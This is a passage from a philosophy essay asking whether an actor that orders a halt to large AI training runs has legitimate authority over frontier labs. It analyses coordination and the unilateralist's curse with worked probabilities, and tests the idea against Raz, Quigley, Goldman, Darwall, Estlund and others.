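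The content of the order also matters more than it does in the choice between doors A and B, which are equally good. Stopping and continuing are not equally good, and a lab that thinks its run is safe will say that the halting actor chose wrongly. To answer it, a defender of the halt has to show that the labs would do better by following one fallible decision than by each of the five deciding for itself.

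### When any one lab can go ahead

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine groups in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air, and each must decide whether to publish. Every scientist wants what is best for everyone and none is unusually careless, but each estimates the value of publishing with some error. The one who overestimates it most is the most likely to publish. Groups like this therefore act too often, and the problem gets worse as they grow.

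Suppose the five labs each consider the same dangerous kind of run, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 per cent. If all five instead follow the ruling of one judge with the same error rate, the chance that the run goes ahead is 20 per cent. If they follow a majority vote, it is about 6 per cent, because at least three labs would have to misjudge the run.

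The single judge knows no more than any lab, so the improvement comes entirely from having one chance of a fatal mistake instead of five. The vote, by contrast, pools what the labs know. A halting actor that polled the labs and followed the majority would therefore judge better than any of them, and its orders could bind them on the ground of greater wisdom.

Mistakes about safe runs also count. If each lab wrongly rejects a safe run with probability 0.2, the chance that all five reject it is about 1 in 3,000, so separate decisions almost never block a safe run. Out of 100 kinds of run, half of them dangerous, the five labs acting separately would allow about 34 dangerous ones and block almost no safe ones. The single judge would allow 10 dangerous runs and block 10 safe ones, for a total of 20 mistakes, and the majority would make about 6. The single judge therefore does better than five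 labs acting separately even if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and much better if allowing a dangerous run is worse.

All this assumes that the labs err independently, which is unlikely if they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and run the same tests. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that in some share of cases all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, right or wrong, while in the rest they judge independently. Each lab still wrongly clears a dangerous run 20 per cent of the time. The chance that the run goes ahead then changes as follows:

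| Share of cases in which all five labs rely on the same evidence | Each lab decides for itself | One judge decides for all | A majority of the labs decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 20% | 6% |
| Half | 44% | 20% | 13% |
| Nine in ten | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At nine in ten, putting one judge in charge prevents only about 5 dangerous runs in 100. The curse is therefore a good argument for the halt only if the labs differ in what they notice or in how much risk they will accept. The claim that all the labs share the same blind spots supports a different argument, for an outside judge with better evidence, and that argument depends on expertise.

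### The same sum for the halting actor

A halt is also something one party can impose alone. Suppose five bodies each have the power to stop AI development everywhere, and each wrongly judges a safe run to be dangerous with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of them stops it is again 67 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in such positions make themselves less likely to act alone. They apply the principle to those who could spoil a joint project as well as those who could launch one. A government about to order a worldwide halt should ask why comparable governments have not done so.

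If the halting actor judges a run dangerous but four equally good bodies have examined it and found it safe, then, starting from even odds, the actor has only a 1 in 65 chance of being right. A lab that clears a run which four equally good labs have rejected has the same chance of being right. But if the possible harm is a catastrophe, a 1 in 65 chance may be enough to justify stopping, and no comparable argument supports the lab's decision to clear a run.

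A defender of the halt can add that a mistaken halt is easier to undo than a catastrophe. This is true of a pause of several months, but less true of a moratorium lasting decades, during which people may die of diseases that a safe system would have helped to cure. It is much less true of a pivotal act, which could leave those who carry it out in control of everyone else. The longer a halt lasts and the harder it is to reverse, the more the halting actor needs the agreement of others before it acts.

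Among the candidates that Barnett and Scher name, this favours a coalition that decides by majority over one government acting alone. It does not favour a collective body such as the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If each of them independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly clearing a dangerous run, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will block a halt that ought to go ahead.

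### Whose reasons, and whose compliance

A fall from 67 to 20 per cent is good for the world, but Raz's test is whether this lab would act better on its own reasons by obeying. Suppose the lab's only relevant reason is not to start a dangerous run itself. It would wrongly start one 20 per cent of the time whether it followed its own judgement or an equally fallible halting actor, so the order does not bind it. The fall from 67 to 20 per cent matters to the lab only if it has reason to prevent a catastrophe that someone else would cause.

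A lab very likely has such a reason. Its staff and their families would be among the victims, and most people accept that anyone who can help prevent mass death without sacrificing too much has a reason to do so. But this is a reason to obey the order only if obeying helps, which depends on what the other labs do.

Suppose the halting actor rules on each run and the other four labs ignore its rulings. If the fifth lab follows them, it replaces its own judgement with one that is just as fallible. Five separate judgements can still let a dangerous run go ahead, and the chance that at least one does stays at 67 per cent. If one of the four already follows the rulings and the fifth lab joins it, the number of separate judgements falls from five to four and the chance falls from 67 to 59 per cent. If all four follow the rulings and the fifth lab does not, only its own judgement and the actor's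 remain, and the chance is 36 per cent. That falls to 20 per cent if the fifth lab follows them too.

If the last lab gives way, the world misses more safe runs. While the lab holds out, the world misses a safe run only if the lab and the halting actor both misjudge it, which happens 4 per cent of the time. When the lab joins, that figure rises to 20 per cent. The world then avoids 16 more of every 100 dangerous runs but loses 16 more of every 100 safe ones. A lab that thought allowing a dangerous run and missing a safe one were equally bad would gain nothing by joining. The case for the order depends on the first mistake being worse, which anyone who favours a halt already believes.

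The halting actor's authority over one lab therefore depends on its effective power over the others. Likewise, in the two-door room, if nobody else had heard the speaker, a person who walked across to door A would only have met a different crowd. Fining a lab gives it a reason to avoid the fine but, as the bandit example shows, no duty to obey. Oddly, fining its four rivals can help create that duty, because the fines may make them stop, and once they have stopped, the lab's own compliance does some good and the order can bind it.

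Raz ties legitimacy, in some circumstances, to the prospect of effective control. He uses this point to distinguish having authority without the power to exercise it effectively, as a parent may with a child, from being entitled to authority but not yet having it, like a duly elected official whom nobody has admitted to office. A treaty body whose inspectors no state has let in resembles the official. It may be the right body to coordinate a halt, but until it can affect what several labs do, coordination gives no single lab a duty to obey it.

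The order can reduce risk without perfect compliance, because each lab that complies removes one more judgement that could be wrong. But the gain can vanish if the order cannot reach one capable lab. Suppose a sixth lab, in a country that rejects the halt, will certainly carry out the dangerous run whatever the others do. If the other five stop, they may delay the catastrophe but will not prevent it, so on this ground the order hardly binds them. Each would still have its own duty not to start a run it should know is too dangerous.

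### Why giving the order great weight is not enough

A peer lab might offer to give the order great weight but still rely on its own judgement. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, defends this attitude for people pursuing their own interests. He argues that if I can get the benefit of my doctor's advice by giving it great weight, I have no prudential reason to give up the final decision as well. Cancer patients often check their doctors' advice against recent research, and he takes this as some evidence that people do not treat even good advice as binding.

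Himma's argument is strongest where the two parties are close in competence, so it would favour a peer lab if knowledge were the only issue.

The argument that an order is only one reason to weigh among others helps the lab much less in a case of coordination, because the benefit comes from what the labs can expect of each other. Suppose each of five labs gives the order enough weight to obey it nine times in ten. If they decide independently, all five obey only 59 times in 100. A lab that knows this has reason to prepare for the other 41, perhaps by keeping its chips and training staff ready, and its rivals will notice. If each lab instead treats the order as settling the matter, the others can plan on its compliance. The idea that an order replaces the subject's own reasons is therefore easier to defend for coordination, where two approaching drivers must already have settled which side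 to drive on, than for advice, where two equally good doctors can each keep an open mind about a patient without harm.

### Whether coordination can stand without expertise

Quigley argues that coordination alone cannot give a state political authority. He grants that it is one of the two main ways in which law can pass Raz's test, but he holds that authority also needs a strong case for deferring to the state's expertise, without which the state would be a blunt instrument of coercion. A tyrant who rules by harsh punishment can coordinate people, sometimes in ways that are better than chaos, yet nobody thinks the tyrant has authority. A regime that spreads an ideology until its citizens freely work together for evil ends has no authority over them either. Quigley still considers coordination necessary, because without it the state would only be an adviser.

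He adds that the benefits of coordination go to everyone, while authority in Raz's theory is supposed to vary from person to person. If coordination justified much of that authority, the theory would become simpler and much closer to that of Thomas Hobbes, who held that people should submit to a common power because life without one is so dangerous.

The tyrant and the ideologues fail Raz's test because they coordinate people on the wrong things, so obeying them does not help their subjects act on the reasons they really have. This failure has little to do with expertise. To avoid it, an authority must judge well enough for the joint result to be better than what people would achieve separately, but it does not have to judge better than each of them. The speaker in the two-door room must know that there is an emergency and that both doors open, but need not know more than the architect.

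For the halt this minimum can be lower than the labs' own standard. The five labs, each right 80 times in 100, made about 34 mistakes between them when they acted separately. A halting actor right only 70 times in 100 would make 30 if every lab followed it, so the order could reduce mistakes even though each lab judges better than the actor. The last lab to join has less to gain. If its four rivals already follow this actor, joining them would prevent 14 more of every 100 dangerous runs but would also stop 24 more of every 100 safe ones, so the lab would need to think the dangerous mistake nearly twice as bad. An actor that did no better than chance would make 50 mistakes, and no lab should follow it unless it thought a dangerous run much worse than a lost safe one. Quigley is right that the halting actor needs trustworthy judgement, but judgement as good as the labs' is enough, and somewhat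 worse judgement may be enough too.

His point about variation is also partly correct. On this ground, the order binds the strongest and weakest labs for the same reason, and the same is true of technically advanced states and those with no testing institute. The authority therefore varies less from person to person, but it still varies by subject, because people have no need to act together on many questions.

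Quigley makes a point in passing that is harder to answer. He thinks the threat of punishment can be enough to keep some common practices stable even without legitimate authority, and that a person's reasons to go along with them are ordinary reasons that depend on what she expects others to do. In a halt, if inspectors have shut down the rivals' chips, a lab already has reason to stop because its rivals have stopped, and the order seems to add nothing. The problem is worse if the halting actor can shut down all five labs itself, because it then does not need anyone to obey.

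In practice its control would have gaps. A limit on the size of training runs would miss smaller runs that better algorithms have made just as dangerous, and a lab might hide part of a run or move it abroad. Where inspectors cannot see, each lab has to rely on the others to treat the limit as binding. The order also sets one limit for all the labs, and without it five labs that wanted to stop might stop at five different sizes. So the duty to obey matters mostly where enforcement does not reach, and it would matter less as enforcement improved.

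### What the order can cover

Coordination gives the halting actor authority only where the labs have to act together. Ehrenberg notes that nobody imagines the authority of the person on the table lasting beyond the emergency or extending to other matters. Egoumenides, in *Philosophical Anarchism and Political Obligation*, quotes a remark of Raz's that is close to his independence condition and adds another limit. Raz says that one reason that can count against accepting an authority is "the intrinsic desirability of people conducting their lives by their own lights". The people who work at a company have projects of their own, even though the company's research plans are not a person's life, and an order that went further than coordination required would override those projects without justification.

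This ground applies well to a joint stop on large training runs, since one lab's mistake can harm everybody. It also applies to the inspections that let each lab see that the others have stopped. It even covers a run that its own lab correctly believes is harmless, because rivals will see a huge run and may be unable to check what the lab knows. If the lab can prove the run harmless in a way the others can check, starting it need not weaken their willingness to stop, and most of the case for forbidding it disappears. A sensible halting actor would provide a procedure for such cases.

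A lab's choice of safety research is different. Suppose five labs can each try a different method of making AI systems safe, and each method has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. If the labs choose separately, the chance that at least one method works is 67 per cent. If the halting actor orders them all to use the method it thinks best, the chance is 20 per cent. These are the same figures as for the dangerous run, but here one success helps everyone, so five separate attempts are better than one. The halting actor might usefully tell the labs which methods the others are trying, so that they do not all choose the same one, but that requires information, not orders. A safety experiment that requires a training run above the limit still falls under the joint stop, because its good purpose does not make the run less dangerous to other people.

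## The view that nobody can tell where the authority ends

A lab can use an exemption only if it knows it has one. Defenders of the exemption assume that a lab can find this out by comparing its own judgement with the halting actor's. Quigley thinks Raz's theory gives people no way to tell, before they act, where an authority ends. His argument casts doubt on both the exemption for expert labs and everyone else's duty to obey.

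### Accidental expertise

Quigley argues that three parts of the theory conflict: authority is piecemeal, it is pre-emptive, and people should be able to use it in deciding what to do. To use it, a person must know whether she is within its limits before she weighs the merits of an order, because within those limits she may not act on her own view of the merits.

The pharmacologist can work out in advance which laws fall under her subject, because it has a name and she trained in it. But someone with no training may also have information about a particular case that the lawmaker lacked, which Quigley calls accidental expertise. This can happen under any law, so nobody can list beforehand the subjects on which they will have it. Anyone who thinks they have it must judge how much their information matters, which means weighing the merits after all.

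One of Quigley's examples is a travel restriction. During a pandemic, a government divides its territory into districts and bans travel between them. Waivers are slow and hard to get, with good reason, since selfish people would exploit easy ones. A resident has a relative in the next district who has an unrelated illness and cannot get proper care. She could help with little sacrifice, but only by breaking the rule. She has no special knowledge of epidemics, and the government has made no mistake. In the strongest version of the example, the relative lives a few streets away, just across the boundary. The boundary had to run somewhere, and the government's expertise has little bearing on whether it should separate these two houses. Quigley thinks she should go, but an authority that excludes her reasons without exception would require her to stay home.

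Quigley's other example is a real one. Early in 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised the public not to wear masks unless they were infected or strongly suspected it, but said medical staff needed masks whether or not they were infected. Quigley thinks the CDC was really worried about a shortage. The academic Zeynep Tufekci, who had no medical credentials, pointed out the inconsistency in a newspaper article that March, and the CDC changed its advice in April. A person with a weak immune system would have done better to reason for herself than to follow one of the best-qualified agencies in the world. She also couldn't have known in advance where the agency's competence ended, because its failure on masks was not a good reason to distrust it on vaccines.

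### An engineer and an official

Suppose an engineer works at the weakest of the five labs, which the order binds on Raz's test. The limit is 100 units of computation. The lab planned a run of 90, but a storage fault destroyed the first 20 units of work, and repeating them would bring the total to 110. The finished model would be much the same as one trained with 90 units, which the order allows. The halting actor does not know about the fault. The engineer needs no view about the dangers of AI to see that the reason for the limit does not seem to apply, just as the resident needs no view about epidemics.

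This case is easier for the halting actor than the travel restriction is for the government, for two reasons. First, waiting a month for a waiver may be terrible for a sick relative, but it will usually cost a lab only money. The engineer can therefore report the fault, and her information can affect the decision without anyone disobeying. Second, a halt forbids some runs but doesn't require any. If the engineer had instead discovered that a permitted run of 90 units was unusually dangerous, the lab could cancel it without breaking any order. Accidental expertise conflicts with a halt only when it favours going ahead, which is also when a lab has the most reason to suspect itself of wishful thinking.

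A finance ministry official in a state with no testing institute could see that two of the halting actor's claims contradict each other, even if she could judge neither. For example, the actor's main published reason for the halt might be that nobody can predict from smaller models whether a run above the limit will be dangerous, while an annex lets the actor's own laboratory finish such a run on the grounds that its tests on smaller models show the result will be safe.

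At least one of the stated reasons must be false, but large runs may still be dangerous. The CDC had a sensible reason for wanting to save masks, though it gave a different one. The halting actor may need this one run to learn how to detect dangerous systems and may have explained itself badly. Or it may want to protect its lead over everyone else, in which case the order fails Raz's requirement that it rest on its subjects' reasons. The official could reasonably keep her state in the halt and demand an explanation of the annex, but she would have reached that decision by deliberating about the order.

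### Obvious mistakes and further inquiry

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz distinguishes significant mistakes from clear ones. If people could disregard every significant mistake, they would have to check each order for one, and the benefit of having an authority would disappear. People can recognize a clear mistake without such a check. If a misprint removed several zeros from the limit, so that the halt banned ordinary spreadsheets, anyone could see the error without studying AI. But if the actor had set the limit ten times too low because of a subtle error in its models of risk, only experts could discover the mistake, and everyone else would do better to obey.

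Quigley accepts both points, but he thinks most of the trouble comes from orders between the two extremes, which are merely suspicious. His hardest example is a bomber pilot near the end of the Second World War. The pilot has good general reasons to defer to his commanders about military benefits and civilian deaths, and they argue that destroying cities will save lives by ending the war sooner. The argument is doubtful but not obviously absurd, and Quigley believes the pilot ought to think hard about it before he takes off. The engineer's case can become suspicious too. If the lab used the lost work to choose better training data for the second attempt, the 20 units were not entirely wasted, and the finished model may be stronger than one trained with 90.

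Quigley's remedy is to deliberate and then apply his bias penalty. How confident someone must be before disobeying depends on the stakes and on the person. In the case of a halt, this brings his view closer to Raz's. If starting a dangerous run is 99 times as bad as cancelling a safe one, a lab should go ahead only when it is more than 99 per cent confident that the run is safe. Quigley says that disobeying only when a mistake is transparent means requiring complete certainty, which he thinks suits children at most. When a catastrophe is possible, a careful adult's threshold would be nearly as high.

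Raz returned to the problem in 2006, asking for more inquiry when more is at stake and adding that an authority's domain includes no part where its subjects can know that it fails the test. Quigley replies with a dilemma. If the inquiry covers only the authority's general reliability, the resident will learn that the government is very good at controlling epidemics, but she will still be outside the boundary of its authority. If it also covers the particular order, she may consider every reason, so the order excludes none. Pre-emption would then apply only to unimportant orders and those that nobody thinks to question.

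Raz has a better answer for a halt than for ordinary law, because a lab can thoroughly investigate one order before deciding whether to treat it as binding, whereas a citizen cannot investigate thousands of statutes. But the lab cannot foresee the storage fault. An inquiry at the start might settle whether the lab is generally the halting actor's equal without settling whether it will later know something decisive about a single run.

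A related difficulty is what the lab's scientists may do during the halt, when Raz would let them think about excluded reasons but not act on them. Quigley imagines an employee who has a sensible rule against leaving work early. Over lunch he uses today as an example while discussing the rule, and realises that today would be an excellent day to leave. It seems bizarre that he must now ignore a conclusion he has already reached. In a halt, such thinking would be part of the scientists' job, since the proposed moratorium would end only when researchers were justifiably confident that work could resume safely. A defender of pre-emption can say that the scientists should send their conclusions to the halting actor and leave the lab's own plans unchanged, which seems reasonable if the actor considers them.

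### Can a habit form around one order?

Quigley proposes to replace pre-emption with habitual obedience. A habit, in his sense, is a trainable disposition that works without deliberation and gives way in unusual circumstances. A commuter drives to work without choosing a route each morning, but if she hears about roadworks she thinks again, and may then consider everything. If she had an exclusionary reason, she would have to ignore certain considerations while deliberating. Quigley uses Raz's own standard to argue that a habit of obeying the law is justified if relying on it is generally the best way for a person to act on her reasons.

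The habit also gives her a modest reason to obey orders that are not very good, because each exception weakens the habit. If she stops to think but knows too little to reach a conclusion, she can still defer. Quigley therefore expects habits to be enough to keep institutions stable in a reasonably just society.

It is hard to see how Quigley's account would work on the first day of a halt. Nobody has obeyed such an order before, so no habit of obeying it exists yet. The five labs may have a general habit of obeying their own countries' laws, but a sudden order to abandon their most valuable projects is the kind of surprise that makes people stop and think. That habit will also be weaker if the order comes from a new treaty body or a foreign coalition. On Quigley's account, every lab would deliberate when the halting actor most needed a quick and uniform response.

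Labs could develop habits of compliance during a moratorium that lasted for years. They would routinely declare new chips, admit inspectors and check the size of each planned run, and engineers who joined after the halt began might do all this automatically. Governments could also start earlier, by requiring labs to report large runs long before anyone orders a halt. This would get labs used to reporting, but obeying an order to shut down is very different.

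Quigley warns that people can become so used to obeying that they obey when they should not. If researchers learned after twenty years how to make large systems safe, officials and labs used to the limit might keep it long after it was needed.

### What a lab would have to know

Placani raises three objections to the knowability condition, Raz's requirement that subjects be able to find out that a body has authority over them. She argues that passing Raz's test shows only that it makes sense to act as if an authority were legitimate, not that there is reason to believe it is. This matters little for finding where the authority ends, because a lab that knew exactly where it did better by treating the order as binding would know what to do, whatever it believed about legitimacy.

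Her objection about values that people cannot compare is more serious. A person is subject to authority only where acting rightly matters more than deciding for oneself, and Raz concedes that sometimes neither consideration outweighs the other, so that whether the person is subject to authority is "undetermined". A lab's wish to run its own research programme counts for little against the safety of millions. A poor country's wish to decide for itself how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines counts for more. There may then be no boundary for further inquiry to find.

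Placani also complains that Raz never fully explains what "right reason" is, although subjects must judge whether an authority brings them closer to it. People who disagree about how to weigh a lost cure against an avoided disaster will disagree about whether the halt is working. She adds that a rule may not show its subjects which reasons it has replaced. If a new disease began to spread and a lab believed a large run could help find a treatment, the lab could not tell from a bare size limit whether the halting actor had already taken that possibility into account. This is another reason for the halting actor to publish its assessments along with the limit.

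### Whom should the public believe?

Suppose the halting actor says that large runs are extremely dangerous, and the leading lab says that they are not. A member of the public who cannot assess the evidence has to decide whom to trust. Kirby reports Raz's view that people who cannot fully follow a justification may still come to see that it holds, partly by relying on what others tell them. Relying on others does not help much when they disagree, as the actor and the lab do here.

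In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, the assessments of people qualified to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice cannot check much of what an expert says in an argument, and she usually cannot tell how well it supports the conclusion. Goldman suggests that she can still learn something from how the experts answer each other. If one answers every point and the other leaves important points unanswered, the first probably knows more. He thinks this evidence is inconclusive, and he trusts quick, smooth replies even less, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. In a dispute about a halt, judging by unanswered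 points could badly mislead the public. A halting actor whose best evidence came from spies, or described how to build something dangerous, would have to leave questions unanswered, and the lab could appear to have won.

Counting experts is no simpler. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. If each expert is right 80 per cent of the time, the novice starts with no view, and three experts who reached their opinions independently think a training run is dangerous while one thinks it safe, the odds that it is dangerous are 16 to 1. If two of the three copied the third, the odds are even. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions. Whichever of them is right,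 a member of the public would need to know who had copied whom among scientists who trained together and move between the same few employers.

Goldman sees credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them are satisfied that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can build models, but weaker evidence that she can judge the danger of a model larger than any that exists, since her examiners could not judge that either.

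Outsiders can see interests more easily. A lab profits if the public believes its run is safe, and a halting actor gains power if the public believes it is dangerous. Statements against the speaker's interest are therefore more credible. A novice would have good reason to listen if the leading lab called its own planned run too dangerous, or if a government that wanted the halt admitted that a certain run was harmless.

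A track record would be the best evidence, but the halting actor has never halted anything before, and if its halt succeeds, nobody will see the disaster it prevented. A lab's predictions are easier to check, since anyone can see in May whether the lab was right in January about what its spring model would be able to do. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, which discusses possible rule by superintelligent AI, Rost (2026) reads Raz as requiring that subjects be able to assess an authority's track record, even if they cannot follow its reasoning. Rost argues that a very large gap in ability threatens their ability to do so. With a first halt, the difficulty arises even between human beings, because there is no record to assess.

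Some philosophers think the search for such tests is a mistake. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving it up. Goldman himself claims only that novices can sometimes have good enough evidence.

### Those who can check and those who cannot

Goldman contrasts the novice with experts who assess each other. He borrows the idea of calibration from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. A scientist calibrates a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with her own, or by relying on others she has already judged this way. Both methods start from her own opinions, which she has reason to trust.

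In a divided halt, the halting actor's authority is hardest to recognise for those who would benefit most from it. The public gains the most by deferring, so it should be the easiest group to have authority over, and the leading lab the hardest. But the leading lab can compare the actor's assessments with what it has seen in its own models, so it has some chance of finding out which of them judges better. A state with a good testing institute can do the same, but the public and states without institutes cannot. The clearest case may be a lagging lab, which knows enough to check some of the actor's work and would still do better by following it.

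Raz can reply that a member of the public need only know that the halting actor judges better than she does, not that it judges better than the labs. That is often easy to know. But if she has no opinion of her own, her realistic alternative to obeying the actor is to believe the leading lab, so she still has to choose between the two. If the lab is right 85 times in 100 and the actor 80, and the lab honestly reports what its scientists think, she would do better to believe the lab.

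The difference in stakes is more helpful to someone who cannot tell whom to believe. If she thinks there is an even chance that the halting actor is right, she gives up very little by staying out of large training runs for a few months, while taking part might contribute to a catastrophe. She therefore has a good reason to comply. That reason gets weaker as the halt goes on, especially for people whose illnesses a safe system might help to cure.

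### Who decides that a lab is expert?

On Raz's view, whether a lab is exempt depends on how well it judges, not on any certificate. But somebody has to decide whether a lab judges well enough. If each lab decides for itself, the lab with the worst judgement may also overrate its judgement, and it has a commercial motive to do so.

Suppose the five labs judge correctly whether a run is dangerous 85, 80, 75, 70 and 65 per cent of the time, and the halting actor does so 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that everyone's mistakes are independent and equally common for dangerous and safe runs. If only knowledge counts, Raz's test exempts the two best labs from the actor's authority. If those two decide for themselves and the other three follow the actor, the chance that at least one lab starts a given dangerous run is about 46 per cent. If all five declare themselves expert and decide for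 themselves, it is about 77 per cent.

If the halting actor decided which labs count as expert, it would be choosing who may question its authority, and it would have an obvious motive to find that none qualified. An independent panel would be better, but its members would need to understand frontier models, and many people who do have worked for the labs or hope to.

A panel could rely less on its members' opinions if it tested the labs and the actor directly. The labs and the actor could each submit sealed forecasts of how a new model would behave, and the panel could publish the forecasts beside the test results. This would give the public a track record and make it harder for a weak lab to call itself expert. It would work best for models below the limit, which the labs could still train. But a lab that forecast their behaviour perfectly might still be wrong about the larger models that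 the halt forbids.

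## The view that knowing better gives no right to command

Suppose an independent panel tested the five labs and the halting actor, and everyone accepted its finding about which of them best judges the danger of large training runs. Some philosophers think this finding would imply nothing about who has to obey whom. On their view, a body gets authority from its standing towards the people it commands, for instance because they chose it, and knowledge cannot replace that standing.

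### The pension adviser

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall offered a counterexample to Raz in 2010. Darwall has reason to save for his retirement, and he would save best by doing whatever a certain financial expert told him without checking her reasoning. Nothing important counts against his doing so, so the expert seems to pass Raz's test. But if he ignored her and bought a worse fund, he would be foolish without violating any right of hers, because she has standing only to advise him, not to give him orders.

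McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, notes that the example does not depend on Darwall's own theory of authority. Raz himself says that anyone who exercises authority invokes a duty to obey. If the expert passes Raz's test but Darwall has no duty to obey, passing the test is not enough for authority.

Raz replied the same year. He agreed that the expert has no authority over Darwall, but denied that she passes the test. Once she names the best fund, Darwall can believe her, and he then knows as well as she does which fund to buy. According to Raz, an instruction fails the test when the only reason to think it correct is that it expresses an expert's view of what is good to do. He made exceptions for instructions that coordinate people or that settle where a vague boundary lies.

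McBride finds two principles behind this reply. One is that the expert must still know better than the subject after she gives the instruction. The other is a form of the knowability condition, without which the subject could not learn the right answer from her. McBride does not say whether the reply succeeds.

The reply protects Raz's test, but it weakens the view that a halt binds the public but not expert labs. Suppose the halting actor announces that runs above 100 units of computation are too dangerous, and a member of the public believes it. On that point she knows what the actor knows. If the actor's only claim to authority was its knowledge, it has no authority over her either. She still has a strong reason not to supply or pay for such runs. If she does so anyway, she wrongs the people she endangers, not the actor.

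The limit of 100 units is easier to defend, because danger probably rises gradually with size and someone has to choose a figure. Raz made an exception for vague boundaries of this kind. A lab may know far more about its models than the halting actor does, but that does not make 95 or 130 the figure everyone else uses.

The reply also has the odd consequence that a citizen who believes the halting actor escapes its authority. A citizen who could know that the actor is reliable but refuses to listen still knows less than it does, and so remains under its authority. Raz could avoid this by counting what people could easily learn as well as what they actually believe, but then the actor's knowledge would give it authority over hardly anyone it could convince.

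Star and Delmas defend Raz differently, by denying that Darwall's experts lack authority. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to get him out of bed at seven. They think the coach's orders bind him, in the sense that others could criticise him for disobeying, though perhaps not blame him morally. They suspect that people doubt this because we rarely know what is best for another adult. If a teacher did know, and her student had good grounds to believe it, her authority would no longer seem strange.

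A stranger who had secretly collected accurate information about the man is a harder case, because it seems odd that the stranger could give the man orders. Darwall could explain this by saying the man made an agreement with the coach but not with the stranger. Star and Delmas say the man has good grounds to trust only the coach. The labs did not hire the halting actor, so it starts out like the stranger. If it later proved its reliability in public tests, it could gain authority on Star and Delmas's explanation but not on Darwall's. Star and Delmas admit that Raz has trouble saying how much a subject must know about an authority. If the requirement is too weak, the authority seems to have no claim on the subject, and if it is too strong, the subject is simply believing an expert.

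Darwall's examples concern a person's own good, but a dangerous training run threatens other people. On his theory, someone whose foot is being stepped on can demand that the other person move, and so can any bystander as a member of the moral community. Anyone endangered by a reckless run can likewise demand that the lab stop, whether or not she knows anything about AI. But she would be demanding that the lab fulfill a duty it already has. Raz says he is discussing the power to impose new duties, and a bystander's complaint does not give her the power to impose one, such as a limit of 100 units.

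### Experts and bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not entitle someone to rule, and he calls the inference that it does the "expert/boss fallacy." He accepts that some people know better about politics, but he holds that power over others is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so rule by experts fails this requirement. He thinks democracy can meet it if its decisions are better than random ones.

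Raz does not make the inference that Estlund criticises, from knowing better to having a right to command, because his test and his independence condition both require more than knowledge. A follower of Raz could also ask why an objection from people who are wrong about the experts should deprive everyone else of good government. Estlund has to say which objections count. A lab's directors' objection to the halting actor looks reasonable if they have honestly studied its record and found it poor, but not if they object because they want to launch a product by spring.

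His complaint does not refute a lab that claims an exemption, because the lab is asking to be free of a boss and does not claim to be one. But a lab that starts a dangerous training run also decides how much danger everyone else will live with. If it defends that decision by saying it understands the danger best, it comes close to the fallacy.

Another of Estlund's ideas could support the halting actor's claim to authority. In his example, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and he refuses to accept her orders. Estlund thinks that because it is wrong to refuse, the passenger is under her authority as if he had agreed. A lab that refused to join a fair joint halt during an emergency might be in the same position. But if several bodies each claimed to be the proper halting actor, the lab might do no wrong in refusing one while accepting another.

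Himma argues that even perfect knowledge would not create a duty to obey. A commander who never made a moral mistake and always ordered exactly what morality requires would only repeat duties his subjects already have. If an infallible commander creates no new duty, neither does a halting actor that is only somewhat more reliable than its subjects.

A halt differs from this example because the duty not to run reckless risks does not set a limit of 100 units. The halting actor's order can make this vague duty precise. Himma's treatment of traffic rules suggests how he would answer. He thinks someone who drives on the wrong side of the road does wrong because she endangers people who expect others to keep to the rule, and that it matters who made the rule only because people follow it. Suppose a lab secretly carries out a harmless run of 110 units and nobody ever finds out. On Himma's view,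 it is hard to see what the lab has done wrong, unless other labs had relied on it to stop. On Raz's view, the lab has broken a duty if the order bound it.

### Coercia and Consentia

Himma also compares two imaginary countries whose citizens are equally good at judging what to do. In Coercia, the officials never make a mistake about which laws there should be, but they believe the citizens belong to an inferior race and never listen to them. The citizens hate the officials and would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, the citizens elect their officials, who judge no better than anyone else but consult people before deciding. If passing Raz's test is enough for legitimacy, Coercia's government is legitimate, while the test doesn't settle whether Consentia's is. Coercia's government would still be legitimate even if it punished illegal parking with death, since the test covers how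 well officials decide what people should do, not how they enforce it.

Raz can answer that he never meant the test to be enough by itself, a point he repeated in 2010, according to McBride. With this answer, he doesn't have to approve of Coercia. It also means that a halting actor cannot establish its authority just by showing that people would do better to follow it.

In *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz argues that Raz's test measures how good an authority's directives are but leaves out how the authority arrived at them. A patient doesn't care whether her doctor read the research herself or asked a colleague, as long as the treatment is right, but people do care how governments reach decisions. They object to a law made behind closed doors, even a good one, because making it that way treats them as people whose views do not matter.

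Hershovitz also thinks Raz starts from the wrong question when he asks what can justify some people in ruling others. In an ideal democracy, citizens bind themselves together, as a football team does when it decides which tournament to enter. A player who voted for another tournament still has to turn up. Hershovitz calls the difficulty of explaining why the "problem of losers", and he does not claim to have solved it. But he thinks deciding together can matter more than deciding correctly, and that a fair procedure may make a government legitimate even when it fails Raz's test.

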